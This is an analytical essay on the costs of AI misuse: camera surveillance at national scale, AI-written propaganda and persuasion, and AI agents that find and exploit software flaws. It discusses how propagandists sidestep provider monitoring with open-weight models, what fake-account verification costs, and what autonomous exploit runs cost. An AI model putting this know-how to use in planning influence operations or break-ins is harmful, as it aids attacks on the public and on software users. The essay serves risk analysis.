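Ignoring footage in which nothing moves would save money. The dashcam tool takes three frames from each clip and skips the clip if their compressed file sizes hardly differ. If 90% of the country's footage shows empty corridors and parked cars, a filter like this would cut Patel's bill to about $3 billion, or allow one frame a second at his original price.

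### How fast the price falls

Patel says a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, so the $30 billion cost would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He suggests that by 2030 it might cost the government less to understand what is happening everywhere in the country than to remodel the White House.

Whether Patel's tenfold figure is right depends on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, took fixed scores on several benchmarks and tracked the lowest price per token of any model that reached each one. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) reported declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, so Patel's figure is cautious by this measure. The steepest declines were also the most recent, however, and may not last.

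Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. This cost can fall more slowly than the price per token because many newer models reason at length before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model uses four times as many tokens, the same task is only 2.5 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues also tried to exclude the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, and estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost about threefold a year.

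The number of tokens in a frame of camera footage depends mostly on the image, and a model that only has to note what it sees needn't reason for long. The price per token is therefore a better guide to cost here than in mathematics, where Erol and colleagues found that a model with a higher price per token produced correct answers much more cheaply. But the benchmarks behind these trends mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and nobody has shown that the price of recognising a shoplifter in blurry night-time footage falls at the same rate.

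Google's successive lightweight models have cost 10, 25 and then 30 cents per million input tokens. The newer ones are more capable, so this doesn't refute a claim about the price of a fixed ability. But it does mean that an agency gets Patel's discount only if somebody sells a model as good as the old one for a cent. An agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid paying a seller's profit margin.

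Patel's forecast for 2030 could hold even if prices fall by less than tenfold a year. If they fall threefold a year, a cost of $30 billion in 2026 becomes about $370 million in 2030. If they only halve each year, the 2030 cost is about $1.9 billion, which a large government could pay without much trouble.

### Getting hold of the footage

The calculation assumes that the frames have already arrived at the government's computers. If a compressed frame takes up 100 kilobytes, each camera would need a connection of 80 kilobits a second to send one every ten seconds, which an ordinary home broadband line can easily carry. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the latest month of frames from all 100 million cameras would cost about $630 million a year, or 2% of Patel's AI bill. But storage prices don't fall tenfold a year, so by the time the AI costs $300 million, storage would cost twice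 as much as the AI.

Ownership is a bigger obstacle. In China the government pays for many of the cameras and points them at public spaces, but CBS News quotes an IHS Markit analyst as saying that American cameras are most common in private businesses such as hotels, restaurants and office complexes. One commenter on sohamrj's post noted that the government usually has to subpoena footage from many separate owners after the event, but worried about companies such as Ring, which the commenter believed could see all its customers' cameras. Another had just attended a city council meeting about a contract for number-plate cameras and learned that the vendor also offers a dashboard that combines feeds from different camera systems and lets users search them in plain English. The vendor also planned to connect civilians' cameras to it.

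Police already use some of this technology. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes software built into citywide "real-time crime centers" that police could also run on footage from homes, shops and schools. No public price exists for connecting every camera in the country, and the cost would depend heavily on whether owners gave access freely, sold it or had to be forced to provide it.

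Patel thinks the law is a weak barrier. He writes that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect data Americans have shared with a third party such as a bank or phone company, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. This is too sweeping, since in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone company's long-term records of a customer's location. Lower courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to film a home for months from a utility pole. A federal appeals court accepted eighteen months of such filming, while Colorado's supreme court held that three months was a search. A brief by Fourth Amendment Scholars (2025) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a man whose backyard the police had filmed this way for ten months without a warrant.

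The appeals court gave as one of its reasons that the police had decided in advance to put up their own cameras and had not tapped into a large existing database of footage. That reason would count against a national system, because an agency that collected the feeds of private cameras across the country would be doing something much closer to tapping into such a database. In another case, three judges warned that a ruling for the police would prevent challenges even if the government searched continuous footage of every home in the United States.

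### What happens when the system raises an alarm

A government that had the footage could afford to run it through a cheap model every ten seconds, but whether it would learn anything useful depends on how often the model is wrong.

Suppose an agency wants to know whenever a camera sees someone holding a gun. With Patel's cameras and frame rate, the model examines 864 billion frames a day. Suppose also, since no one has published an error rate for such a system, that it raises a false alarm on one frame in a million, and that a person paid $30 an hour takes five minutes to check each alarm:

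864 billion / 1 million = 864,000 false alarms a day

864,000 × 5 minutes = 72,000 hours of checking a day

72,000 hours × $30 × 365 days = $790 million a year

The agency needs 9,000 people on eight-hour shifts every day, which is feasible, but the work would be tedious and reviewers would find it hard to stay alert. If 1,000 real incidents happen each day and the model detects 900 of them, about one alarm in 960 is genuine. A reviewer who checks 96 alarms per shift would see a real gun about once every ten shifts.

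One error in a million frames is also a demanding standard. The burden grows in proportion to the error rate:

| False alarms | Per day | Reviewers needed each day | Cost of checking per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 frames | 864,000 | 9,000 | $790 million |
| 1 in 100,000 frames | 8.6 million | 90,000 | $7.9 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 frames | 864 million | 9 million | $790 billion |

A model that is right about 99.9% of harmless frames would still raise enough false alarms to need nine million reviewers a day. Checking an alarm costs $2.50 and processing a frame costs a hundredth of a cent, so the reviewers cost more than the AI once false alarms exceed one frame in 25,000. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper and no more accurate, that threshold falls to one in 250,000, because checking an alarm still costs $2.50.

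The agency could reduce the number of false alarms. Errors tend to repeat. For example, a camera facing a shop window full of toy guns will set off an alarm every ten seconds, and software can merge those alarms into one. A more expensive model could also recheck each alarm before a person sees it. Rechecking 864 million alarms a day at one cent each would cost about $3.2 billion a year, and if the second model rejected 99.9% of them, 864,000 a day would remain. But this works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and it will also reject some alarms triggered by real guns.

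Search tools can also return false matches. The dashcam program has no minimum standard for a match, so when sohamrj searched for a Cybertruck and the footage contained none, it returned a different large truck. An embedding can find "a tall man in a trenchcoat", as one commenter noted, but finding a particular man calls for face recognition, which adds its own costs and errors.

False alarms are much less of an obstacle to an agency that already knows where to look. Suppose it wants to find one person in a day's footage from 1,000 cameras around a demonstration. At Patel's rates, the AI costs $864. With one false alarm per million frames, the agency has about nine to check, which takes one person 45 minutes. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie considers it technically possible for anyone with enough money to go further and use public cameras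 to list everyone at a demonstration.

Reading written records would cost even less. McKenzie says that US banks send a financial-crimes agency about four million reports of suspicious activity a year, and that nobody reads 99.99% of them. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, a model at Patel's price could read a year's reports for $800. Even if it wrongly flagged 1% of them and an analyst spent an hour on each, 20 full-time analysts could clear the 40,000 mistakes in a year. The government already holds these reports, so it could start without new cameras or anyone else's permission.

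## The cost of AI-written propaganda

Governments and political groups paid people to write fake social media posts long before AI could do the job. Researchers call these campaigns influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive attempts to sway a target audience. Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the data Twitter released on accounts it removed between 2018 and 2021 include roughly 17 million posts linked to Serbia and 5 million linked to Russia. In 2023 Musser published a model of how much money AI could save the people who run influence operations.

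Musser's cost model covers only part of a propaganda operation, because it estimates the cost of writing the text and treats the cost of spreading it as already paid. According to *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, by Goldstein, Sastry, Musser and colleagues, a propagandist needs a suitable AI model, reliable access to it, a way to spread the text, and readers whom the text affects.

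### When AI is cheaper than a writer

Musser assumes that a person reviews the AI's drafts and discards the bad ones. The model has five main inputs:

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| w: hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 |
| L: posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 | 15 |
| a: how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 | 6 |
| c: price of one draft from the AI model | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 |
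| p: share of drafts that are usable | left open | |

The wages and writing speeds come from job adverts and reports about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory". The review speeds come from studies of programmers using AI to write code, because Musser had no data on propagandists.

A post written by hand costs w / L. With AI, a person reviews aL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w / (aL) to review plus c to generate. Only a share p is usable, which gives:

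cost per usable post = (w / (aL) + c) / p

AI breaks even when this equals w / L, which happens when:

p = 1/a + cL/w

At the midpoints:

by hand: $5.47 / 15 = 36.5 cents a post

with AI: $5.47 / 90 + $0.01 = 7.1 cents a draft

break-even share: 7.1 / 36.5 = 19%

A model that produces one usable draft in five is therefore worth using. Musser's Monte Carlo simulation gives a higher average for the break-even share of usable drafts, 25%, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. Slow reviewers account for most of the difference. If reviewing is only twice as fast as writing, the break-even share is at least 50%. If it is ten times as fast, the share falls only to a little over 10%.

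If 75% of drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 9.4 cents (7.1 / 0.75), and a campaign of 10 million posts saves about $2.7 million. Musser's simulation gives an average saving of $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser reports a maximum cost reduction of about 70%, for a highly reliable model.

These savings apply only to posts that a person would otherwise have written. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts in the Twitter data were automated quotations from the Quran, which AI could hardly make cheaper. But the model leaves out improvements in quality. Copied text and clumsy translations have often exposed foreign propagandists, and AI makes both easier to avoid.

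### Monitoring and home-made models

A company that sells access to its model can find and block customers who use it for propaganda. Musser assumes that regaining access takes half an hour to two hours of work, worth $6.84 on average. If 75% of the model's drafts are usable and the propagandist's only alternative is to write by hand, the company has to detect about 4% of drafts to make the model not worth using.

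Monitoring a commercial model is much less effective when an open-weight model is available, because the propagandist can switch to it. Musser estimates that if the open model is 90% as reliable as the commercial one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

Another of Musser's figures seems to be wrong. For a commercial model with 75% usable drafts and an open one with 70%, the paper puts the maximum cost of monitoring at $740,000. But monitoring can't cost propagandists more than they would lose by switching, which at the midpoints is:

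10 million × 7.1 cents × (1/0.70 − 1/0.75) = $68,000

The 95% range in Musser's paper extends to $3 million, but even the most expensive inputs in the paper's ranges give only about $930,000. The correction strengthens the conclusion that monitoring does little once a good open model exists.

A state could also train its own model in secret. Musser supposes that an existing open model produces 85% usable drafts after $600 of extra training. He also supposes that a new model would produce only usable drafts and cost $4.6 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-3. The new model would save about 1.25 cents a post compared with the open model, so recovering the money would take about 370 million posts, or 410 million in the simulation. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but they come from scattered officials, none of whom would save enough to justify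 the expense. Musser concludes that even states with many large campaigns are unlikely to gain economically from training a model for this purpose.

### The same posts at 2026 prices

Suppose each draft takes 500 tokens of instructions and background and 100 tokens of output. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the August 2026 prices used for the camera estimate, that costs:

500 × $0.30 / 1 million + 100 × $2.50 / 1 million = 0.04 cents

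This is 25 times less than Musser's midpoint, yet the cost per usable post falls only from 9.4 cents to 8.2, and the break-even share from 19% to 17%. The reviewer's wages now make up more than 99% of the cost, so further price cuts will make almost no difference unless the propagandist also cuts back on reviewing.

Someone who posted every draft unread would pay $4,000 to generate 10 million posts. Musser thinks this could work when the aim is to distract people and the quality of each post doesn't matter. Distribution would then be the largest expense. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 finding that about ten euros buys 200 fake comments, or roughly 5 cents each. At that rate, 10 million comments would cost about $500,000, which is 125 times the AI bill but less than the $810,000 that Musser's reviewers would cost.

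The 5 cents presumably covers both writing and posting, and it is far below the 36.5 cents that Musser's propagandist pays for writing alone. Crude comments were evidently already cheap, so AI should save the most on posts that have to sound like a particular kind of person.

### Accounts and detection

To open an account, a propagandist usually needs a phone number that can receive a code by text message. Dealers openly sell access to such numbers, and the Cambridge researchers tracked their prices for a year to July 2025. The average was $0.26 for a US number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. Prices are higher in Japan because SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. Researchers found a network of 1,140 AI-run accounts on X. Verifying that many accounts would cost about $114 at X's global average of $0.10 each.

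That price is for one attempt to verify an account. When the researchers tried this with US Facebook accounts, one large dealer's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent number costs $1.24 per working account at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%.

The cost of verification per post depends on how many posts the account makes before the platform removes it. At 26 cents per account, verification costs more per post than human review only if the account is removed within three posts. Over 1,000 posts, it adds almost nothing to the cost of each. There is no good public estimate of how many posts a fake account makes before it is caught, or of what operators spend on disguising their locations and making accounts look established. Musser acknowledges that maintaining accounts often costs more than producing content.

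### The cost of a changed mind

Even a complete cost per post would not show what it costs to persuade someone, because a post may reach nobody, or only people who already agree with it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares AI chatbots with political advertising by their estimated cost per persuaded voter.

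In one experiment, 5,198 people chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about university fees for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher on the same subject, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people, a newer Claude model and three issues, chatbots had no advantage over real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

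The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each, including about 5 cents for the AI. Offering people $1 to have a conversation reduced the total cost per conversation to $2.64. On Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, a conversation cost $2.39. If 5% of these people stay persuaded, the cost per persuaded voter is $74 for the ads without payment, $53 with the $1 offer, and $48 on Prolific.

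For advertising, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. People pay less attention to ads in ordinary life than in a survey, so they asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest:

5 cents / (5% × 1%) = $100 per persuaded voter

They applied no such discount to the chatbots, as they acknowledge. The comparison looks very different when both get the same one:

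| | Full survey effect | 14% survives | 1% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online ad | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $48 | $340 | $4,800 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by unpaid Meta offer | $74 | $530 | $7,400 |

The published result compares the $100 at the top right with the $48 to $74 in the first column. Someone who agrees to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so it is reasonable to assume that chatbots keep more of their effect than ads do. But even against an ad that keeps only 1% of its effect, the Prolific chatbot has to keep about half of its effect to be cheaper. Against an ad that keeps 14%, the chatbot costs more even if it keeps all of its effect. The 5 points assumed for the ad are also generous, because they come from the teacher's three-minute video, and nobody measured the lasting effect of the shorter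 ads.

Newer AI models seem more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign ads. But greater persuasiveness alone doesn't make them cheaper than ads. If a chatbot's lasting effect doubled to 10 points, the Prolific figure would still be $24, against $7 for an ad at the median expert's discount.

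### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a person or an AI that argued for it. The comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

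| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

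The AI's one large advantage was speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were poor at noticing false ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the most persuasive AI arguments also tended to be the least accurate.

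An AI that is only as persuasive as a human debater would still save a propagandist a great deal of money. Fourteen minutes of a debater's time cost £7 at the study's basic wage, before bonuses, while the AI in Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments cost about five cents a conversation. The main expense is then paying the listener, which comes to £2.80 for 14 minutes at the £12 an hour that participants earned.

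In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, but a charity that paid listeners £12 an hour would spend £2 on a ten-minute conversation to raise an extra 21 pence. To cover that expense, the charity would need people who accepted much less money to talk or donated much more.

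Most of the persuasion also wore off. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

How much this fading matters depends on when the vote is held. The 13-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured in 2025 implies a cost of $18 per persuaded voter on Prolific on the day of the conversation. If that effect faded as the one in the British experiments did, the cost would be about $125 after most of a year. A campaign therefore has good reason to wait until the last week, but it must then find all its listeners within days.

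### Finding an audience

It is hard to find people who will listen to AI-written propaganda. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 wrote the chatbot more than one message. Showing that ad to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes at the same response and persuasion rates, for roughly $4.2 million. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes if the 5% persuasion rate is discounted to 1% of its value, or 294,000 votes if it is discounted to 14%, the median expert's estimate.

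Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the long, attentive conversations behind their results are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on how far a message moves each person and too little on how many people see it. An AI companion or assistant that people already talk to every day would avoid the recruitment cost, but its owner would have to use it for propaganda or fail to notice someone else doing so.

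Fake posts can work without anyone agreeing to a conversation, but people still have to read them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites a large experiment in which a single AI-written message shifted policy attitudes by about 6 points. The experiment put the message in front of participants, whereas most social media users would scroll past it.

Suppose a fake post persuades one reader in 2,000, the rate used in the $100 estimate for advertising. Writing and reviewing it with AI costs 8 cents, and distributing it costs another 5. With ten real readers per post, each persuaded person costs $26, compared with $83 if a person writes the post. The AI-written post costs $260 per persuaded person with one reader and 26 cents with 1,000. The number of readers therefore matters far more than who wrote the post, but no good public estimate of it exists. Sellers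 offer 90,000 views for about ten euros, but those views are fake.

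## The cost of finding and exploiting a software flaw

An exploit either works or it doesn't, so its success is easier to measure than that of a propaganda post meant to change minds. Several researchers have published the cost per success of using an AI system. Their figures range from 5 cents to $20,000, and all of them could be right, because each counts a different kind of spending and a different kind of success.

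One difference between the estimates is whether the AI already knows about the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so an attacker has to find it first. A one-day is publicly known, but some computers still have it because their owners haven't installed the fix.

### An exploit for $8.80

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested ten AI models on 15 known flaws in isolated copies of open-source software. Each model ran as an agent, with a short program that let it use tools such as a web browser and a terminal over many steps. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries. The other nine models exploited none.

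A run used about 347,000 tokens of input and 1,700 of output, and 40% of runs succeeded. At the prices of the time:

347,000 × $10 / 1 million + 1,700 × $30 / 1 million = $3.52 per run

$3.52 / 40% = $8.80 per successful run

The better-known 87% is the share of flaws (13 of 15) that GPT-4 exploited at least once in five runs, so it doesn't belong in this division. Many successful runs exploited a flaw that another run had already exploited. Five runs on each of the 15 flaws cost $264, or about $20 for each of the 13 that GPT-4 exploited. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each flaw would pay less.

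Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. The agent took about as many steps as before, so 75 runs would again cost roughly $264 but yield a single exploit. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could rarely exploit it.

Fang and colleagues compare the $8.80 with the cost of a human expert who earns $50 an hour and needs 30 minutes per flaw. The expert would cost $25, making the AI 2.8 times cheaper. But the 30 minutes is an estimate, not a measurement of experts working on these 15 flaws. If the expert needed two hours, the AI would be 11 times cheaper, and if the expert needed only ten minutes, the expert would cost slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that their figures for human labour are rough and meant only to show trends.

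The comparison also leaves out the work of checking, although the researchers judged every run by hand. At $50 an hour, the AI loses its advantage if a person needs more than about eight minutes to check each run:

($3.52 + $6.48) / 40% = $25

Checking matters even more when tokens are cheaper. The same number of tokens would cost about 11 cents at Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's August 2026 prices, though nobody has measured how often that model would succeed on these flaws.

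### When more tokens buy more exploits

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published by the security researcher Sean Heelan in January 2026, describes a test in which the AI had no published exploit to copy. One of Heelan's agents had found a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He then asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

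Heelan allowed each run 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, and gave each agent ten runs. If he means ten runs per scenario, and if GPT-5.2 cost about the same, the 120 runs cost at most about $3,600, or $90 per exploit. The hardest scenario needed a larger budget. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working on the problem at once and estimates the true cost was closer to $150. These amounts exclude the cost of finding the flaw and the time he spent setting up the tests.

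He expects that the number of hackers a group employs will soon limit it less than the number of tokens it can afford. For a task to work this way, he sets two conditions:

- An agent can search for a solution without human help, in a suitable environment and with the right tools.
- An automatic check can tell the agent quickly and accurately whether the solution works.

Writing exploits meets both conditions. The agent can run its exploit on a copy of the program and see whether the program does something it should not be able to do, so checking an attempt costs almost nothing.

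The rest of a break-in is harder to automate, because an attacker can't rehearse all of it on a copy. A wrong move inside a victim's network may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan thinks his experiments provide less information about this part. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell AI agents that run large computer systems, where one mistake can also be disastrous.

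Heelan's prices may not apply to harder targets either. QuickJS has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan would like AI companies to report how many billions of tokens they spent attacking Firefox or Linux and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. A failed campaign with a large, known budget would put a lower limit on the price of an exploit.

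### Exploits for five cents

The lowest price comes from Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*. Node.js packages are pieces of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. The researchers' system, based on the inexpensive model GPT-5-mini, reads a package, looks for four kinds of flaw, writes exploits and runs them. It may try up to three times on a package. Ni and colleagues report three averages:

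- $0.089 per package examined
- $0.084 per package that the system exploited
- $0.050 per valid exploit

The last figure is the lowest because one package can yield several exploits. It is also low because 776 of the 1,036 packages came from collections of code with known weaknesses. The system wasn't given the locations of those weaknesses, but it rarely spent money searching code that had none.

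The other 260 packages were new releases, which the researchers sampled from those containing suspicious patterns. The system's automatic check accepted exploits for 84 of them, but only 36 survived a manual review. If these packages cost the average amount to examine:

260 × $0.089 = $23

$23 / 36 = $0.64 per exploitable package

That is 13 times the headline price, and it doesn't include the reviewers' pay. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each of the 84 packages, the cost would rise to ($23 + $840) / 36 = $24. The reviewers rejected exploits that, for example, worked only because the agent had replaced part of the environment with a fake. Ni and colleagues think this review was strict and probably excluded some real flaws.

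To break into a system with a working exploit for a package, an attacker still has to find a program that uses the package and lets outsiders reach the flaw. Many of the flaws in one of the test collections had never been officially listed, for reasons such as the package having few downloads or its developers assuming that other software would filter dangerous input.

### Simulated companies and a real network

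In the Fortune article *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, Goldman (2026) reports on tests by the security companies Wiz and Irregular in which AI agents solved nine of ten hacking challenges for less than $50 in model costs. Human researchers would typically charge close to $100,000 for such work. According to CTech, the companies based the challenges on well-known incidents, and an experienced person solved each one before the agents tried.

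Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* includes unsuccessful runs in the AI's expected cost per success for each solved challenge. The $100,000 is harder to interpret because Goldman doesn't explain where it came from. It would pay for 2,000 hours of work at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed, so it probably reflects what companies pay people to find serious flaws, not the time it takes to solve the challenges. The ratio of 2,000 to 1 therefore compares the AI's running costs with a market price.

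In the main tests, the agents had a specific target. The companies also ran a "Broad Scope" version, in which the agents were given a wide domain and had to decide what to attack. SC Media reports that the cost per success was typically 2 to 2.5 times higher and that the agents could no longer solve the same nine challenges. They jumped from one part of the domain to another and rarely pursued a promising lead far enough.

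At 2.5 times the price, a $50 success would cost $125, which is still very cheap. But the average may leave out what the agents spent on challenges they never solved. In a hypothetical case, agents solve six challenges for $45 each and spend $100 on each of three others without success. The average for the solved challenges is $45, but the total cost per success is ($270 + $300) / 6 = $95.

Every challenge also contained a hidden "flag" that proved the agent had succeeded. Wiz notes that real hacking has no such marker and that progress is less clear, so results outside the laboratory would probably be noisier.

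The best-known price from a Stanford team's test of AI agents on a real network is $18 an hour, regardless of how many flaws an agent finds. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford’s AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) describes an agent called ARTEMIS that searched the university's network for 16 hours. The study itself, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, reports that the network had about 8,000 computers and that ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws, outperforming nine of ten professionals. If the $18 rate applies to the run that found them, the cost was 16 × $18 / 9 = $32 per flaw.

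### The $20,000 search of OpenBSD

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the general public because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. It also produced "several dozen more findings", none of them as serious.

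The price of this flaw depends on what is counted. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". An attacker could pay that little only by knowing in advance which run would succeed. An average run cost under $20, and the whole campaign cost up to $20,000 for one flaw of this severity. If "several dozen" findings means 36 to 60, each finding of any kind cost at most about $330 to $560 on average.

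Anthropic's researchers had the model rank the files in a program by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then told each agent to focus on a different file, so the thousand runs were not repeated attempts at the same problem. Another thousand runs on the same files might find new flaws, or mostly the same ones.

A single serious flaw is also a poor basis for estimating the average cost of finding one. If such flaws turned up once in 3,000 runs, or $60,000 per flaw, a search of 1,000 runs would still find at least one 28% of the time. If they turned up three times in 1,000 runs, or $6,700 per flaw, a search of the same size would find no more than one 20% of the time. Anthropic's result is reasonably consistent with either rate. Anthropic also chose which searches to describe, and a company is more likely to publicise a search that found a 27-year-old flaw than one that found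 nothing.

The cost per validated finding is unknown. Anthropic hires security professionals to check reports before it sends them to the software's maintainers, but the post gives neither their pay nor the number of OpenBSD findings they confirmed. In a sample of 198 reports from various projects, they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. False reports seem to be rare for the type of bug Anthropic focused on, because an automatic tool can confirm it. All 112 such bugs that an earlier model reported in Firefox were real. People still have to work out which bugs matter and which are duplicates. To use invented numbers, if they spent four hours on each of 50 findings at $100 an hour, checking would cost as much as the AI and double the price per finding from $400 to $800.

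An attacker can skip much of this work, because one good flaw may be enough. But the OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, not take control of it. A similar search of FFmpeg, software that handles video, cost about $10,000 over several hundred runs. It found several important flaws, but the one the post describes in detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Anthropic reports the cost of exploits separately. Mythos Preview turned one known Linux flaw into a working exploit in half a day for under $1,000, and another in less than a day for under $2,000. Each exploit lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, but only if the machine has a setting turned on that most well-protected machines disable.

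The researchers picked these two from a larger set of successes. They had given the model a list of 100 known flaws. It chose 40 to attack, and more than half of the attempts worked. If each of the 40 attempts cost between $1,000 and $2,000 and 21 succeeded, the cost per success was between $1,900 and $3,800.

Carlini and colleagues say that a skilled person has historically needed days to weeks for each such exploit. At $50 an hour, three days of work cost $1,200 and three weeks cost $6,000, so the AI may not have been much cheaper. Specialists probably charge more than that, however, and there are few of them. A buyer can run a hundred copies of a model at once, so for many attackers the time saved may matter more than the money.

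Mythos Preview built several exploits for major web browsers, the kind that would be worth the most, but Anthropic's post does not say what they cost. *Failure got cheap*, Vauda's essay on the economics of AI hacking, reports that a broker called Crowdfense offers up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit.

Outsiders can check that the OpenBSD flaw existed, but they must rely on Anthropic for the number of runs and the cost. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched when the post appeared, so Anthropic kept their details secret. It published cryptographic hashes of some reports, which will later let outsiders confirm that Anthropic had those reports in April, but not what they cost to produce.

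### What cheaper models could reproduce

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that finding such flaws doesn't require a model like Mythos. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing system. He gave small, cheap models the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully and another came close, while one classified the code as secure.

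Each model received the function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to consider, whereas Mythos Preview had started with the whole program. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, one reader compared the two tasks to telling a needle from a single straw and finding a needle in a haystack. The tested models also had no tools and could not run code, so the tests did not show that they could build a working exploit. Fort acknowledges these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search.

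After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code, and only one model was right every time.

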